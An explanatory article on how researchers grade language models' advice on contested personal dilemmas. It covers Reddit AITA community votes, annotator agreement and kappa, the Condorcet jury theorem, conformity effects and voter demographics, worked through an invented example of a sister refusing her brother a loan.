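# Reference standards for judging model advice on contested personal dilemmas

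## What is being graded, and why is there no answer key?

People ask language models for advice on private quarrels and decisions, such as whether to skip a wedding, how to answer a parent, or whether to lend money. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put requests for personal guidance at roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with its model Claude. To score how well models advise, researchers must compare each answer with something, called the reference standard. In school arithmetic, this is the answer key. Contested personal dilemmas, on which sensible people disagree, have no answer key, so researchers use substitutes, and the score depends partly on which substitute they pick.

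In an invented case with invented numbers, a woman lent her brother money, and he spent it on a holiday. Now he cannot pay his rent and asks her for another loan. She refuses and wants to know whether she was wrong. Of 100 readers, 62 say she is not at fault and 38 say she is. The majority label, the verdict that most readers gave, is "not at fault". The verdict distribution is 62 to 38, and the consensus level, the share of readers who sided with the majority, is 0.62.

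### Verdict, reasons and advice

Suppose a model tells the sister that she did nothing wrong, because relatives never owe each other anything, and that she should now tell the whole family where the first loan went. The reply contains a verdict (she is not at fault), a reason for it, and advice on what to do next. Most of the 62 readers who cleared her would accept the verdict, but many would reject the reason, and some would think the advice disastrous. A grader who checks only the verdict would give this reply full marks.

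In practice, judges can also agree on a verdict but give different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral scenarios. For part of the set, the judges also picked the principles behind their judgment from a fixed list of ten, such as harm, promise-keeping and gratitude. The three strongest models matched the human majority label on 88% to 89% of scenarios. But on the everyday scenarios, the overlap between the principles that people and models picked was only 0.35, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical choices). The human annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.42, although they too agreed on about 88% of verdicts. Because people who reach the same verdict often give different reasons, a low match on reasons doesn't prove that the models reason badly.

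A grader can at least distinguish the decision a reply recommends from the value behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a planned study of how people rely on AI advisors, uses replies to everyday dilemmas in which the decision and the value vary separately. It reports that a language model that read 72 such replies without seeing the design identified the intended decision in 71 and the intended value in 68.

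Advice needs yet another kind of score. The grading prompt in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 to rate five points: whether the tone fits, whether the reply grasps the particular situation, whether it is honest when honesty is uncomfortable, whether following it could leave the person worse off, and whether it is too long. None of these points concerns who was at fault, and some replies contain no verdict to grade. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models a dilemma with no instruction to judge it, and 21% of the replies withheld judgment.

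Wording also affects how people rate a reply, even when the verdict stays the same, so a quality rating and a verdict score measure different properties. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took forum comments that told the poster "you were wrong" and had a model rewrite them to engage more with the poster's point of view while keeping the conclusion. Their 200 participants rated the rewritten comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The same treatment added only 0.13 points to replies that models had written, so the size of the effect depends on how blunt the original was.

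### Predicting people and judging well

A second confusion is between a model's ability to predict what most people would say about the sister and its ability to work out whether she did wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Discerning What Matters* with an analogy to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at arithmetic. Similarly, a model that always names the popular verdict can forecast opinion, but it may not be able to judge whether someone did wrong.

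Some researchers explicitly aim only to predict moral judgments. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected 32,000 real-life anecdotes to predict how a community would judge them. They place the work in descriptive ethics, which studies the moral judgments people make, rather than prescriptive ethics, which asks what people ought to do. It is a mistake to read a descriptive score as a prescriptive one. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write a *Nature* paper on testing the ethics of AI models, makes a related distinction in his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026). He defines moral performance as producing acceptable answers, and moral competence as producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. A model that predicts judgments without responding to those considerations shows moral performance at most.

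The arithmetic comparison shows that forecasting and judging are different tasks, but it doesn't provide a way to measure judging. In arithmetic, the answer key shows which popular answers are wrong. The loan dilemma has no key that either the 62 readers or the 38 can appeal to, so anyone who thinks the 62 are mistaken has to argue for it.

### Four substitutes for a key

Even outside moral questions, checking advice is different from comparing it with other people's advice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) uses the example of a family looking for a car with a certain number of seats on a fixed budget. Anyone can look up the recommended car and see whether it meets those requirements, whether or not anyone else named it. Where no such check is possible, the study compares the recommendations with a reference list of products that people named in online replies to the same request.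 It reports agreement with the top-weighted product and agreement with any product on the list, because the same recommendations score differently under the two rules. The sister's question has a few checkable parts, such as how much rent her brother owes, but the rest has to be judged against a reference standard.

Four reference standards are in use. A community vote is the judgment that members of an online forum reach on a post through comments and upvotes. Lay annotators are people without training in ethics whom researchers recruit to judge cases or rate advice, such as the 590 who compared pairs of answers for Kilov and colleagues. Ethicists set the standard either by judging cases themselves or by writing a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer to a given case should make or avoid. Professional philosophers wrote the rubrics for *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues,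 2025). A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answer.

Researchers often combine them. In MoReBench, philosophers write the rubric and a model judge decides whether the answer satisfies each point (Zhu and Lazar, 2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*). Saying only that the test uses an expert standard therefore leaves out the model's role in grading.

### The five labels of AITA

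Most community votes in this research come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), where people describe a conflict and strangers say who was at fault. The forum draws 2.8 million visitors a week, according to Chen, Shin and colleagues' *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) explains that commenters give their verdict with one of five labels, and that after 18 hours a bot attaches the label in the highest-scored comment to the post as the official verdict. The table compares each label's share of individual comments with its share of official verdicts. The comment shares come from Lourie and colleagues' count of part of their collection, and the verdict shares come from Reagle's figures for November 2022 to April 2023, published in *amitheasshole flairs*.

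| Label | Who is in the wrong | Reduced to | Comments (Lourie and colleagues) | Official verdicts (Reagle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | The poster | At fault | 29.8% | 16% |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | Everyone | At fault | 4.8% | 4% |
| NTA ("not the asshole") | The other party | Not at fault | 54.4% | 72% |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | Nobody | Not at fault | 8.9% | 5% |
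| INFO ("more information needed") | Undecided | Left out | 2.1% | 2% |

Studies commonly reduce the five labels to two. Chen and colleagues merge YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH, and leave INFO out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the same grouping when they ask whether a change of wording shifts the blame to the narrator.

The merger discards readers' judgments of the brother. A reader who answers NTA blames him and a reader who answers NAH blames nobody, but after the merger both count as "not at fault". The merger can also change which verdict is most popular. Suppose 62 readers clear the sister, 33 with NTA and 29 with NAH, while 38 blame her, 35 with YTA and 3 with ESH. YTA is the most popular of the five labels, but when they are merged into two, the same votes clear her by 62 to 38.

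### Percent agreement and kappa

To compare a model with a reference standard, or two human judges with each other, the simplest measure is percent agreement: the share of cases on which both give the same verdict. It flatters everyone when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. With *p* for the observed agreement and *c* for the agreement expected by chance,

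kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two judges read 100 dilemmas and each says "not at fault" on 80 of them. They agree on "not at fault" in 70 cases and on "at fault" in 10, so percent agreement is 80%. If each had instead picked verdicts at random, saying "not at fault" 80% of the time, they would agree on "not at fault" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on "at fault" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each judge had used the two verdicts equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

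AITA's actual verdicts are close to the lopsided version. By Reagle's counts, about 79% of the official verdicts are "not at fault" once the labels are merged and undecided posts are excluded. A program that answered "not at fault" for every post would match the forum about 79% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Merging labels also raises percent agreement by making chance matches more likely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 free-form model replies and classify the verdict each implied. The two readers agreed on 66.1% of replies with five categories (kappa 0.57) and 88.7% with two (kappa 0.76). Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement shows that it rose from about 21% to about 53%. Agreement did improve beyond chance, since kappa also rose, but the raw percentages exaggerate the gain.

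### Why nobody can write the key

Most studies still use a reference standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the model's judgments with a standard, which ranges from crowd workers' labels to expert opinion. Only 10 test whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds, regardless of the reference standard. That count may be too high, because the survey's discussion calls the testing of verdicts against an acceptable range "still untouched". All but one of the 69 papers evaluate verdicts, while 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. The survey covers moral tests in general, and just 14 of the papers use real-life cases, so it describes the wider field more than the grading of personal advice. Its search ended in July 2025.

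Snoswell and colleagues think the habit rests on a mistake. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that the disagreement does not show that one side has reasoned badly. Making an answer key from these people's judgments requires a rule for combining them. Different rules give different results, as the two ways of counting the sister's votes did, and we can't tell from the votes which rule is right.

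Worse, the combined judgment may be inconsistent. Suppose three readers agree that the sister is blameless if and only if her brother misused the first loan and misusing a loan forfeits the next one. The first reader believes both claims and clears her. The second believes only that he misused the loan, and the third believes only that misuse forfeits the next one, so both blame her. Majorities therefore hold that he misused the loan, that misuse forfeits the next one, and that she was wrong to refuse. A key made by majority vote would contain all three views, though no single reader could hold them together without contradiction.

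Grading a model's reasons instead of its verdict is open to the same objection. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that methods which score a model's reasoning against human experts still depend on a human key, and that such a key does not carry over to a public with plural values. Some researchers accept this point but still use a reference standard and make only modest claims for it. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a pragmatic comparison point, not moral truth. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) makes a similar concession about advice by instructing graders not to mark a reply down merely because they would have recommended something else.

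Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases. If the sister had instead taken the rent money out of her brother's account and spent it on a holiday for herself, hardly anyone would clear her, and a model that did would be mistaken. Advice can be extreme too. Reasonable people differ over whether she should lend him the money, but none of them would tell her to forge his signature on a loan application. A grader can therefore mark some answers wrong even when no single answer is right, which is why the survey favors testing whether a model stays within reasonable bounds.

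The exception leaves the original loan dilemma without an answer key, and we can't tell from agreement alone which cases are extreme. For example, Lourie and colleagues include an anecdote in which the narrator shut the door on a salesperson who hadn't yet spoken. All seven recorded votes put the salesperson in the wrong, but the narrator's friend thought the narrator had been rude, which is not an unreasonable view.

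## How far do people disagree about everyday dilemmas?

How much people disagree depends heavily on the question. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave three annotators 100 everyday dilemmas adapted from the DailyDilemmas collection. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bully students and can stay silent or report it. The annotators chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading what would go wrong under each option. They also judged whether the text portrays the person it describes (here, the bully) as good, bad or neutral, and which option would be better for that person, morality aside. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more judges.

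| Question | Agreement between pairs of annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do, from the dilemma alone | 65–68% | 0.32 | about 49 |
| What to do, after reading the consequences | 66–69% | 0.36 | about 52 |
| How the text casts the person | 83–89% | 0.71 | – |
| Which option is better for the person | 94–98% | 0.92 | about 94 |

The last column is calculated from the pairwise figures. With three annotators and two options, every dilemma ends in a 3–0 or 2–1 vote. All three pairs of annotators agree on a 3–0 dilemma, but only one pair agrees on a 2–1 dilemma. For pairs to agree 66% of the time on average, the annotators must have been unanimous on about 49 of the 100 dilemmas and split on the other 51. If they had chosen at random, they would be expected to be unanimous on 25.

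The same people read the same texts and chose between the same two options, so they could tell who would gain and still disagree about what to do. In the loan dilemma, all 100 readers might accept that a second loan would be best for the brother this month and still divide 62 to 38 over what his sister should do. This contrast also makes it unlikely that the annotators were just not paying attention. It is less clear than it looks, though, because the consequences described in the texts sometimes revealed who would benefit. In the bullying case, the friend is said to be held accountable if the teacher reports him.

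Researchers also cannot get an answer key by switching to the question on which people agree. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them.

### Which cases researchers keep

Agreement also depends on how researchers choose their cases. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) deliberately left ambiguous dilemmas out of ETHICS, the test of more than 130,000 examples they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For the short scenarios on everyday morality, they asked workers to write one case in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers labeled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The longer scenarios come from AITA. The researchers added up the upvotes behind each verdict and kept posts with at least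 100 votes if at least 95% were for the same verdict.

The 95% rule would exclude the loan dilemma, but the four-out-of-five rule might not. If five readers judged the sister and each had a 62% chance of clearing her, at least four would agree about 44% of the time. In about one in six of those agreements, the majority would find her at fault. Agreement among five people is therefore weak evidence that a case is clear. ETHICS relies a good deal on its writers having aimed for clear cases.

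High agreement on ETHICS items is partly a result of this selection. Machidon and colleagues had three people label each of 500 ETHICS items and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755, more than twice the figure for what to do in the DailyDilemmas cases. The correction for chance doesn't explain the gap, because chance agreement is about 50% in both studies. But the questions also differ, since some ETHICS items ask whether a character shows a certain trait, which is closer to describing someone than to deciding what to do.

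Other researchers select for disagreement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) started from 3,272 AITA posts and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. Chen and colleagues chose 135 posts and required a minority of 30% to 50% for 105 of them. Neither set shows how divided the forum usually is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) is better suited to that question because it covers 22,451 posts from half a year and records a consensus level for each.

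### The spread of votes in Scruples

The Scruples collection, by Lourie and colleagues, also contains 626,714 judgments on both clear and divisive cases. The table shows the votes on five of its AITA anecdotes, with the labels merged into two verdicts. The consensus level excludes people who asked for more information.

| What the narrator did or might do | At fault | Not at fault | More information needed | Consensus level |
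|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a car towed after telling its owner not to park there | 0 | 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Build a whole gym routine around one machine | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Send a stranger who wanted a hookup to the Holocaust museum | 22 | 38 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Not tip when collecting a takeout order | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Keep quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.53 |

Lourie and colleagues picked these anecdotes as illustrations, so the anecdotes show how widely the votes range but not how common each kind of split is. The researchers class the gym story as clear-cut, although two of the seven people who gave a verdict said the narrator was not in the wrong.

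Many of the splits rest on few votes, since the median anecdote has eight judgments. If eight random readers judged the sister, a majority would blame her 14% of the time and they would tie 22% of the time, even though 62% of the wider group clears her. Because a handful of commenters may not mirror wider opinion, even a program that knew the exact probability of every verdict on every anecdote would sometimes fail to name the label with the most votes. Lourie and colleagues estimated that it would score about 0.71 on F1, an accuracy measure that reaches 1 when every label is right. They averaged F1 over the five labels, so the rare ones count as much as the common ones.

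### Why readers disagree about the loan

Some readers may disagree because they lack facts. If they aren't told whether the brother will be evicted for missing the rent, those who assume he will are more likely to blame his sister. A study can test for this by adding facts and checking whether verdicts converge. In the second round of the DailyDilemmas study, adding consequences raised kappa only from 0.32 to 0.36. But Shafiei and colleagues added facts only about what would happen next, and left out past facts such as whether the brother had promised to repay. The same annotators also answered both times and may have stuck to their first choice. Giving the fuller version to new readers would be a stronger test. The forum's INFO label is a poor measure of this kind of disagreement because it counts only readers who noticed a gap and declined to judge, and misses those who guessed and gave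 a verdict.

Readers can also interpret the same facts differently. One takes the sister's refusal as punishment for the holiday, and another takes it as a sign that she no longer trusts her brother. Researchers could check for such differences by asking people to describe what happened before they judge it. The question about how the text casts the person is similar, and its kappa of 0.71 suggests that readings vary much less than verdicts do. Misreading may also explain some differences between countries. When Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short scenario, the majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, but did not test this. Clear instructions can narrow the range of readings. For example, Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to assume ordinary circumstances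 and not to add hypothetical facts.

People who agree on the facts and how to interpret them may still weigh the same values differently. Two readers may both care about helping family and being honest about money, but only one puts helping family first. Such conflicts are probably common on AITA, since *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* found that most dilemmas there combine at least two topics, such as family and money.

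People's written reasons could show whether they weigh values differently, but the evidence from them is limited. Machidon and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether excuses for not meeting a request were reasonable, which is close to the sister's situation. The moral principles they selected overlapped by only 0.265, compared with 0.42 on everyday scenarios. These selections show which values an annotator noticed, but not which one decided the judgment. Chen and colleagues invited free-text explanations and received them for 64% of judgments, but sorting these by type of reasoning did not establish why people kept or changed their verdicts.

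Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 people answer the same 20 questions about which of two actions was less ethical, then checked whether a few underlying traits could explain who disagreed with whom. The traits explained little, so these people did not divide neatly into a few groups with similar moral views. However, the questions paired unrelated actions at random, which may have made the answers more erratic than judgments of a single story.

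Finally, some answers are careless. A reader who skims the post may miss that the brother spent the first loan on a holiday, and blame the sister for that reason alone. Scruples includes a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, and Lourie and colleagues screened the workers who labeled it with a method called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which scores each worker's reliability by how well their answers agree with other workers'. This can catch people who click at random, but it can also mistake a thoughtful person who often dissents for a careless one. Workers still disagreed after the screening, splitting 3–2, for example, over whether it was worse to expel a man from a hobby group for his concealed gun or to press a date to try new foods.

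The screening did not cover the anecdotes, whose votes come from forum comments. A program extracted those votes and misread some of them, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from these errors.

Attention checks are a fairer way to screen participants, because they test whether people are reading and not whether they agree. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 2,159 of the 2,171 people who finished passed at least two of three checks.

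Repeat questioning is further evidence against carelessness as the explanation. If random slips caused all the disagreement, people would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another. Chen and colleagues' control group judged each dilemma, labeled its topic and then judged it again without seeing anyone else's votes. They changed their verdict or became less confident in only 5.3% of cases. On most of the dilemmas in that experiment, two random forum commenters would disagree 42% to 50% of the time. The second judgment came only minutes after the first, so memory may have made people look more consistent than they are, but it could explain the difference only if it hid a great many slips.

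### Bad data or a finding?

The argument that low agreement means bad data comes from tasks with definite answers. If three people disagree about whether a photo contains a dog, at least one of them is wrong, and a test built on their labels may penalize a model for being right. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement because they wanted unambiguous labels. The same problem can affect tests on contested dilemmas. If three random readers judged the sister, a majority would blame her 32% of the time. A model that said she was not to blame would be marked wrong in about a third of such tests, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

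Lourie and colleagues argue that some situations really do divide people, and that a model should learn to predict when this will happen, which requires scoring methods that keep the minority's votes. The evidence favors this view over the explanation that annotators were careless, since the people who disagreed about what to do agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit. Discarding the contested cases also removes dilemmas like the sister's, which are the ones people are likely to want advice on.

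Some of this disagreement may not be moral. For example, some of the 38 readers who blame the sister may have assumed an eviction that nobody mentioned, and a fuller account might change their minds. None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement comes from missing facts or different readings of the story, and how much comes from people weighing the same considerations differently.

A kappa of 0.32 therefore supports only the conclusion that one annotator's verdict, or the majority of three, is too unstable to serve as an answer key for the whole set. It doesn't show that the annotators did poor work or that no answer is better than another, since people also disagree about hard factual questions that have answers. It also doesn't mean that every dilemma in the set is contested, because the three annotators were unanimous on about half.

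A low kappa from three annotators is also weak evidence of how the public would divide on a particular case. Even when 90% of people agree on a dilemma, three random readers will split 2–1 about 27% of the time. Estimating that division takes many more readers, and even with 100, the figure of 62% who clear the sister has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way.

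## What does a community vote measure?

An AITA vote records how one forum's readers react to one person's account of a quarrel. The weight it deserves as a reference standard depends on who those readers are, how much they influence one another, and whether other people would judge the same stories the same way.

### How a post gets its verdict

Suppose the sister posts the story of the loan. Readers reply with one of the five labels and, ideally, a short reason. Chen and colleagues explain that a label counts toward the verdict only if the comment replies directly to the post, so a label in an argument between two commenters has no effect. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) reports that about half of all comments contain no label and that a comment with two different labels is invalid.

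Readers also vote on the comments. Under the forum's rules, they should upvote comments whose label they think is right and downvote only spam, harassment and off-topic remarks. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The bot fixes the official verdict at 18 hours, and later comments and votes cannot change it.

Published descriptions disagree about how the bot chooses a verdict. *Am I the Bad One* (Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel, 2022) and *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* say that the top comment decides, but Goglia and colleagues report that the bot adds up the upvotes on all comments with the same label. The two rules can give different verdicts. In an invented thread under the sister's post, 62 comments clear her and 38 blame her. One blaming comment, posted early, has 800 upvotes, and the other 37 have 10 each. Two clearing comments have 400 upvotes each,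 and the other 60 have 10 each.

| Rule | Not at fault | At fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the comments | 62 | 38 | Not at fault, with 62% |
| Add up the upvotes | 1,400 | 1,170 | Not at fault, with 54% |
| Take the top comment | 400 | 800 | At fault |

Upvotes have the advantage of including readers who never comment. But one reader can upvote twenty comments that make the same point, so an upvote total isn't a count of people.

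Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than upvotes when they built MoralMoments, the collection of 135 AITA posts used in their experiment. One reason was that Reddit gives only the vote total at the time of download, so nobody can reproduce the count later. The other was that votes tend to favor the majority or the official verdict, which they attribute to social cascades, where people follow those who voted before them. Upvotes are therefore more likely to exaggerate a majority than to overturn it the way the top comment does in the invented thread.

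Official verdicts blame posters less often than individual comments do, as the earlier table of labels shows. In other data, 38% of the 7 million verdicts behind MoralMoments blame the poster, excluding requests for more information, compared with 22% of the official labels on the 110,000 posts that Alhassan and colleagues collected. A majority rule could produce this gap even if voters didn't copy each other. If every post split 62 to 38 in the poster's favor, the rule would clear every poster. The choice of posts may add to the gap, because Alhassan and colleagues dropped posts with low scores, and Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, found that posts judged "not at fault" typically score higher.

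### The case for trusting the crowd

The posts describe conflicts that people say are real, with history and detail that invented test cases usually lack. Commenters take part voluntarily and publish their reasons. The median MoralMoments post has 215 verdicts, whereas many research datasets rely on three to five annotators. Posts on the forum don't typically get that many, however. Only 9,998 of the 102,998 posts that Chen and colleagues started with had at least 50 usable verdicts.

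The verdicts also follow moral distinctions. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) sorted 369,161 AITA posts into 29 types and calculated how often commenters blamed the poster in each. They blamed posters more often for intentional harm (39%) than for unintended harm (35%), and more often for deliberate dishonesty (43%) than for concealing something (35%). Psychologists find the same patterns in controlled experiments. Commenters blamed posters least often (24%) for failing to do what someone wants or expects in a relationship, which is roughly what the sister did when she refused the loan. This is good evidence that commenters respond to what happened in the story, but it doesn't show that they reach the right answer.

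The strongest argument that they do is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number *n* of people vote independently, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

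where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 75% of the time, and a majority of 99 voters about 98% of the time. Individual errors tend to cancel out, while the slight tendency to be right adds up.

If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 99 voters is right about 2% of the time.

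The theorem's assumptions imply near certainty that the sister is blameless. Suppose we start with no view on whether she was wrong and assume that each of the 100 readers has a 60% chance of judging correctly. Each vote to clear her multiplies the odds that she is blameless by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote to blame her divides them by 1.5. She has 24 more votes for her than against, so the odds come to 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000 to 1. Nobody should be that sure about a question on which 38 of 100 people disagree, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

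One questionable assumption is that a correct verdict exists at all, which Snoswell and colleagues doubt for dilemmas like this one. Another is that voters are right more often than not. We can't check this without an answer key, and the votes themselves don't help, because we would expect a 62–38 split whether each reader had a 62% chance of being right or a 38% chance. Pooling votes can magnify voters' competence, but the theorem can't establish that they are competent. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that independent and diverse views can make a group more accurate without guaranteeing that its moral judgment is correct.

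It is reasonable to assume that most people judge well in extreme cases, such as stealing the brother's rent money. There is much less reason to assume this in closely divided cases, where researchers most need a standard.

### Do voters judge independently?

AITA commenters can read one another's comments before they write, so they don't vote independently in the way the theorem requires, though how much this matters is an open question.

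In a randomized experiment with 2,159 participants, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's verdicts. Each participant read two of the 135 MoralMoments dilemmas, gave a verdict on each, and rated their confidence. One group then saw what share of the forum's commenters agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how certain the commenters on each side sounded, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. Everyone then judged each dilemma again. The forum's figures came from 54,827 verdicts, and participants saw none of the commenters' arguments.

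People who saw how the forum had split switched verdicts or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The figure was 10.6% for those who saw only how certain each side was, and 12.1% for those who saw both. These changes were much more common among people who learned that they were in the minority than among those who learned that they were in the majority (27.3% against 7.9%). Seeing the split also made some people more confident in their original verdict. This happened to 25.9% of those who weren't already at maximum confidence, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

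Since the participants received no new facts or arguments, only the numbers can have changed their judgments. The effect would also tend to make a vote look more lopsided than people's separate opinions. But about 84% of judgments did not weaken, and the 15.9% that did include cases where people kept their verdict and only lost confidence, so this is far from general herding.

The effect on the forum could be larger or smaller. The participants had committed to a verdict before seeing anyone else's, while a forum reader may see the top comment first and have no earlier verdict to defend. Forum readers also see arguments, and it is reasonable to change your mind because of a good one. This complicates the case for the vote, because reading other people's reasons might make each voter more competent but also makes the voters less independent.

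Even moderate dependence between voters can make the majority much less reliable. Suppose 99 voters each have a 60% chance of being right. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they form nine independent blocs of 11, and everyone in a bloc votes the same way, there are effectively only nine votes, and the majority is right about 73% of the time.

Evidence from the forum is mixed on whether commenters conform to the official verdict. Goglia and colleagues collected 6,366 AITA threads and analyzed the 4,695 that had at least 50 comments after the verdict appeared. If people conform, disagreement should fall once they can see the verdict, but it stayed about the same. In the 12 hours after the announcement, new commenters gave the official label more often than people had in the 12 hours before if it was YTA or NTA, and less often if it was ESH or NAH.

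Some of this divergence would disappear if the labels were merged into two. A newcomer who answers YTA when the official verdict is ESH disagrees with the verdict but still blames the poster. However, that doesn't explain why labels that blame someone became more common after NAH verdicts.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues asked the same people twice, whether or not they had anything to say. Goglia and colleagues counted the comments of people who chose to write. Only about 1% of users returned to give another label after the announcement, so almost all of the late verdicts came from newcomers. Suppose 100 readers arrive after the official verdict that the sister is "not at fault". Before seeing it, 70 would have agreed, and 10 of the other 30 change their minds after seeing it. If only 10 of the 80 who now agree comment, but 8 of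 the 20 who disagree do, the new comments split 10 to 8. The thread then looks more divided even though its readers have moved toward the majority.

Goglia and colleagues did find that a larger share of comments had no label after the announcement, which fits the idea that people see little point in voting on a settled case. Their measure of disagreement may also have been slow to register a change. They calculated it from all the comments so far, so a few dozen late ones would barely affect a thread that already had hundreds. They don't claim that the announcement caused the shifts, because people who arrive after 18 hours may differ from those who arrive early.

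The experiment is better evidence about independence, because it randomized who saw the split. The thread study covers what happens after the official verdict is final, so it doesn't show how much early commenters and upvoters influenced that verdict. The thread study is more relevant to researchers who count comments, because a count that includes late comments mixes people who had seen the official label with people who hadn't.

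### Who votes?

The most complete data on the forum's users come from an August 2019 survey that a journalist ran with the moderators' help for VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides*. More than 15,000 people answered. 77% were aged 18 to 34, and 3.4% were 45 or older. About 63% were women, more than 80% were white, and about 90% lived in North America or Europe. Three quarters placed themselves on the left, from center-left to far left, and just under 70% had never been married.

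These figures are old and come from volunteers, who made up about 1.5% of the forum's users. Women may have been more willing to complete the survey, so the real share of women could be lower. Still, the sample would have to be badly skewed for the forum to resemble the general public in age or politics. In the sister's case, a 60-year-old reader with grown-up children might see a duty to a brother differently from a single 22-year-old, though the survey didn't test this.

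Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. A count of comments excludes people who never comment, while an upvote total can include them. The two methods therefore sample different groups of people as well as adding up their opinions differently. Only 2.7% of respondents said they visited mainly to help the poster, while 39% said they came because the posts were entertaining.

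A skewed group of voters could also treat some posters unfairly. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) examined 33,421 posts that stated the poster's gender and age. The odds of being judged at fault were 2.21 times as high for men as for women, which works out at roughly 31% of men and 17% of women. Either readers judge men more harshly for the same behavior, or men post about worse behavior.

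To separate these explanations, the researchers used language models to pair stories by men with similar stories by women. The stories had to be on the same topic, and their writers had to be within five years of each other in age. Fairly loose matching produced 699 pairs, in which men were still judged at fault more often, by 6 percentage points. Stories about friendship and relationships accounted for most of the difference. People then checked 100 of the pairs and found that 63% described similar situations. In those pairs the gap was 3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the other checked pairs it was 30 points, so poor matches probably produced much of the overall difference.

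The study makes it unlikely that bias explains most of the original gap, but it doesn't justify the flat denial in its title. The margin of error for the similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favor to 16 points against them, so there could still be a bias large enough to matter. The 699 pairs also cover only about 6% of the men's posts.

A small average effect also doesn't show that individual voters are impartial, because if men went easier on men and women went easier on women, the two biases could cancel out. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) analyzes 126,716 comments by people of known age and gender and links the verdicts to intergroup bias. If such biases are common, the verdict on a post depends partly on which readers see it.

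### Only one side of the story

These readers hear only from the poster. The sister decides what to include, and her brother doesn't get to reply. Peter Ditto, a psychologist whom VICE interviewed, explains why this might matter. People tend to explain their own behavior by their circumstances and other people's by their character. A poster gives readers the circumstances as she saw them, and readers with the same information tend to see things her way.

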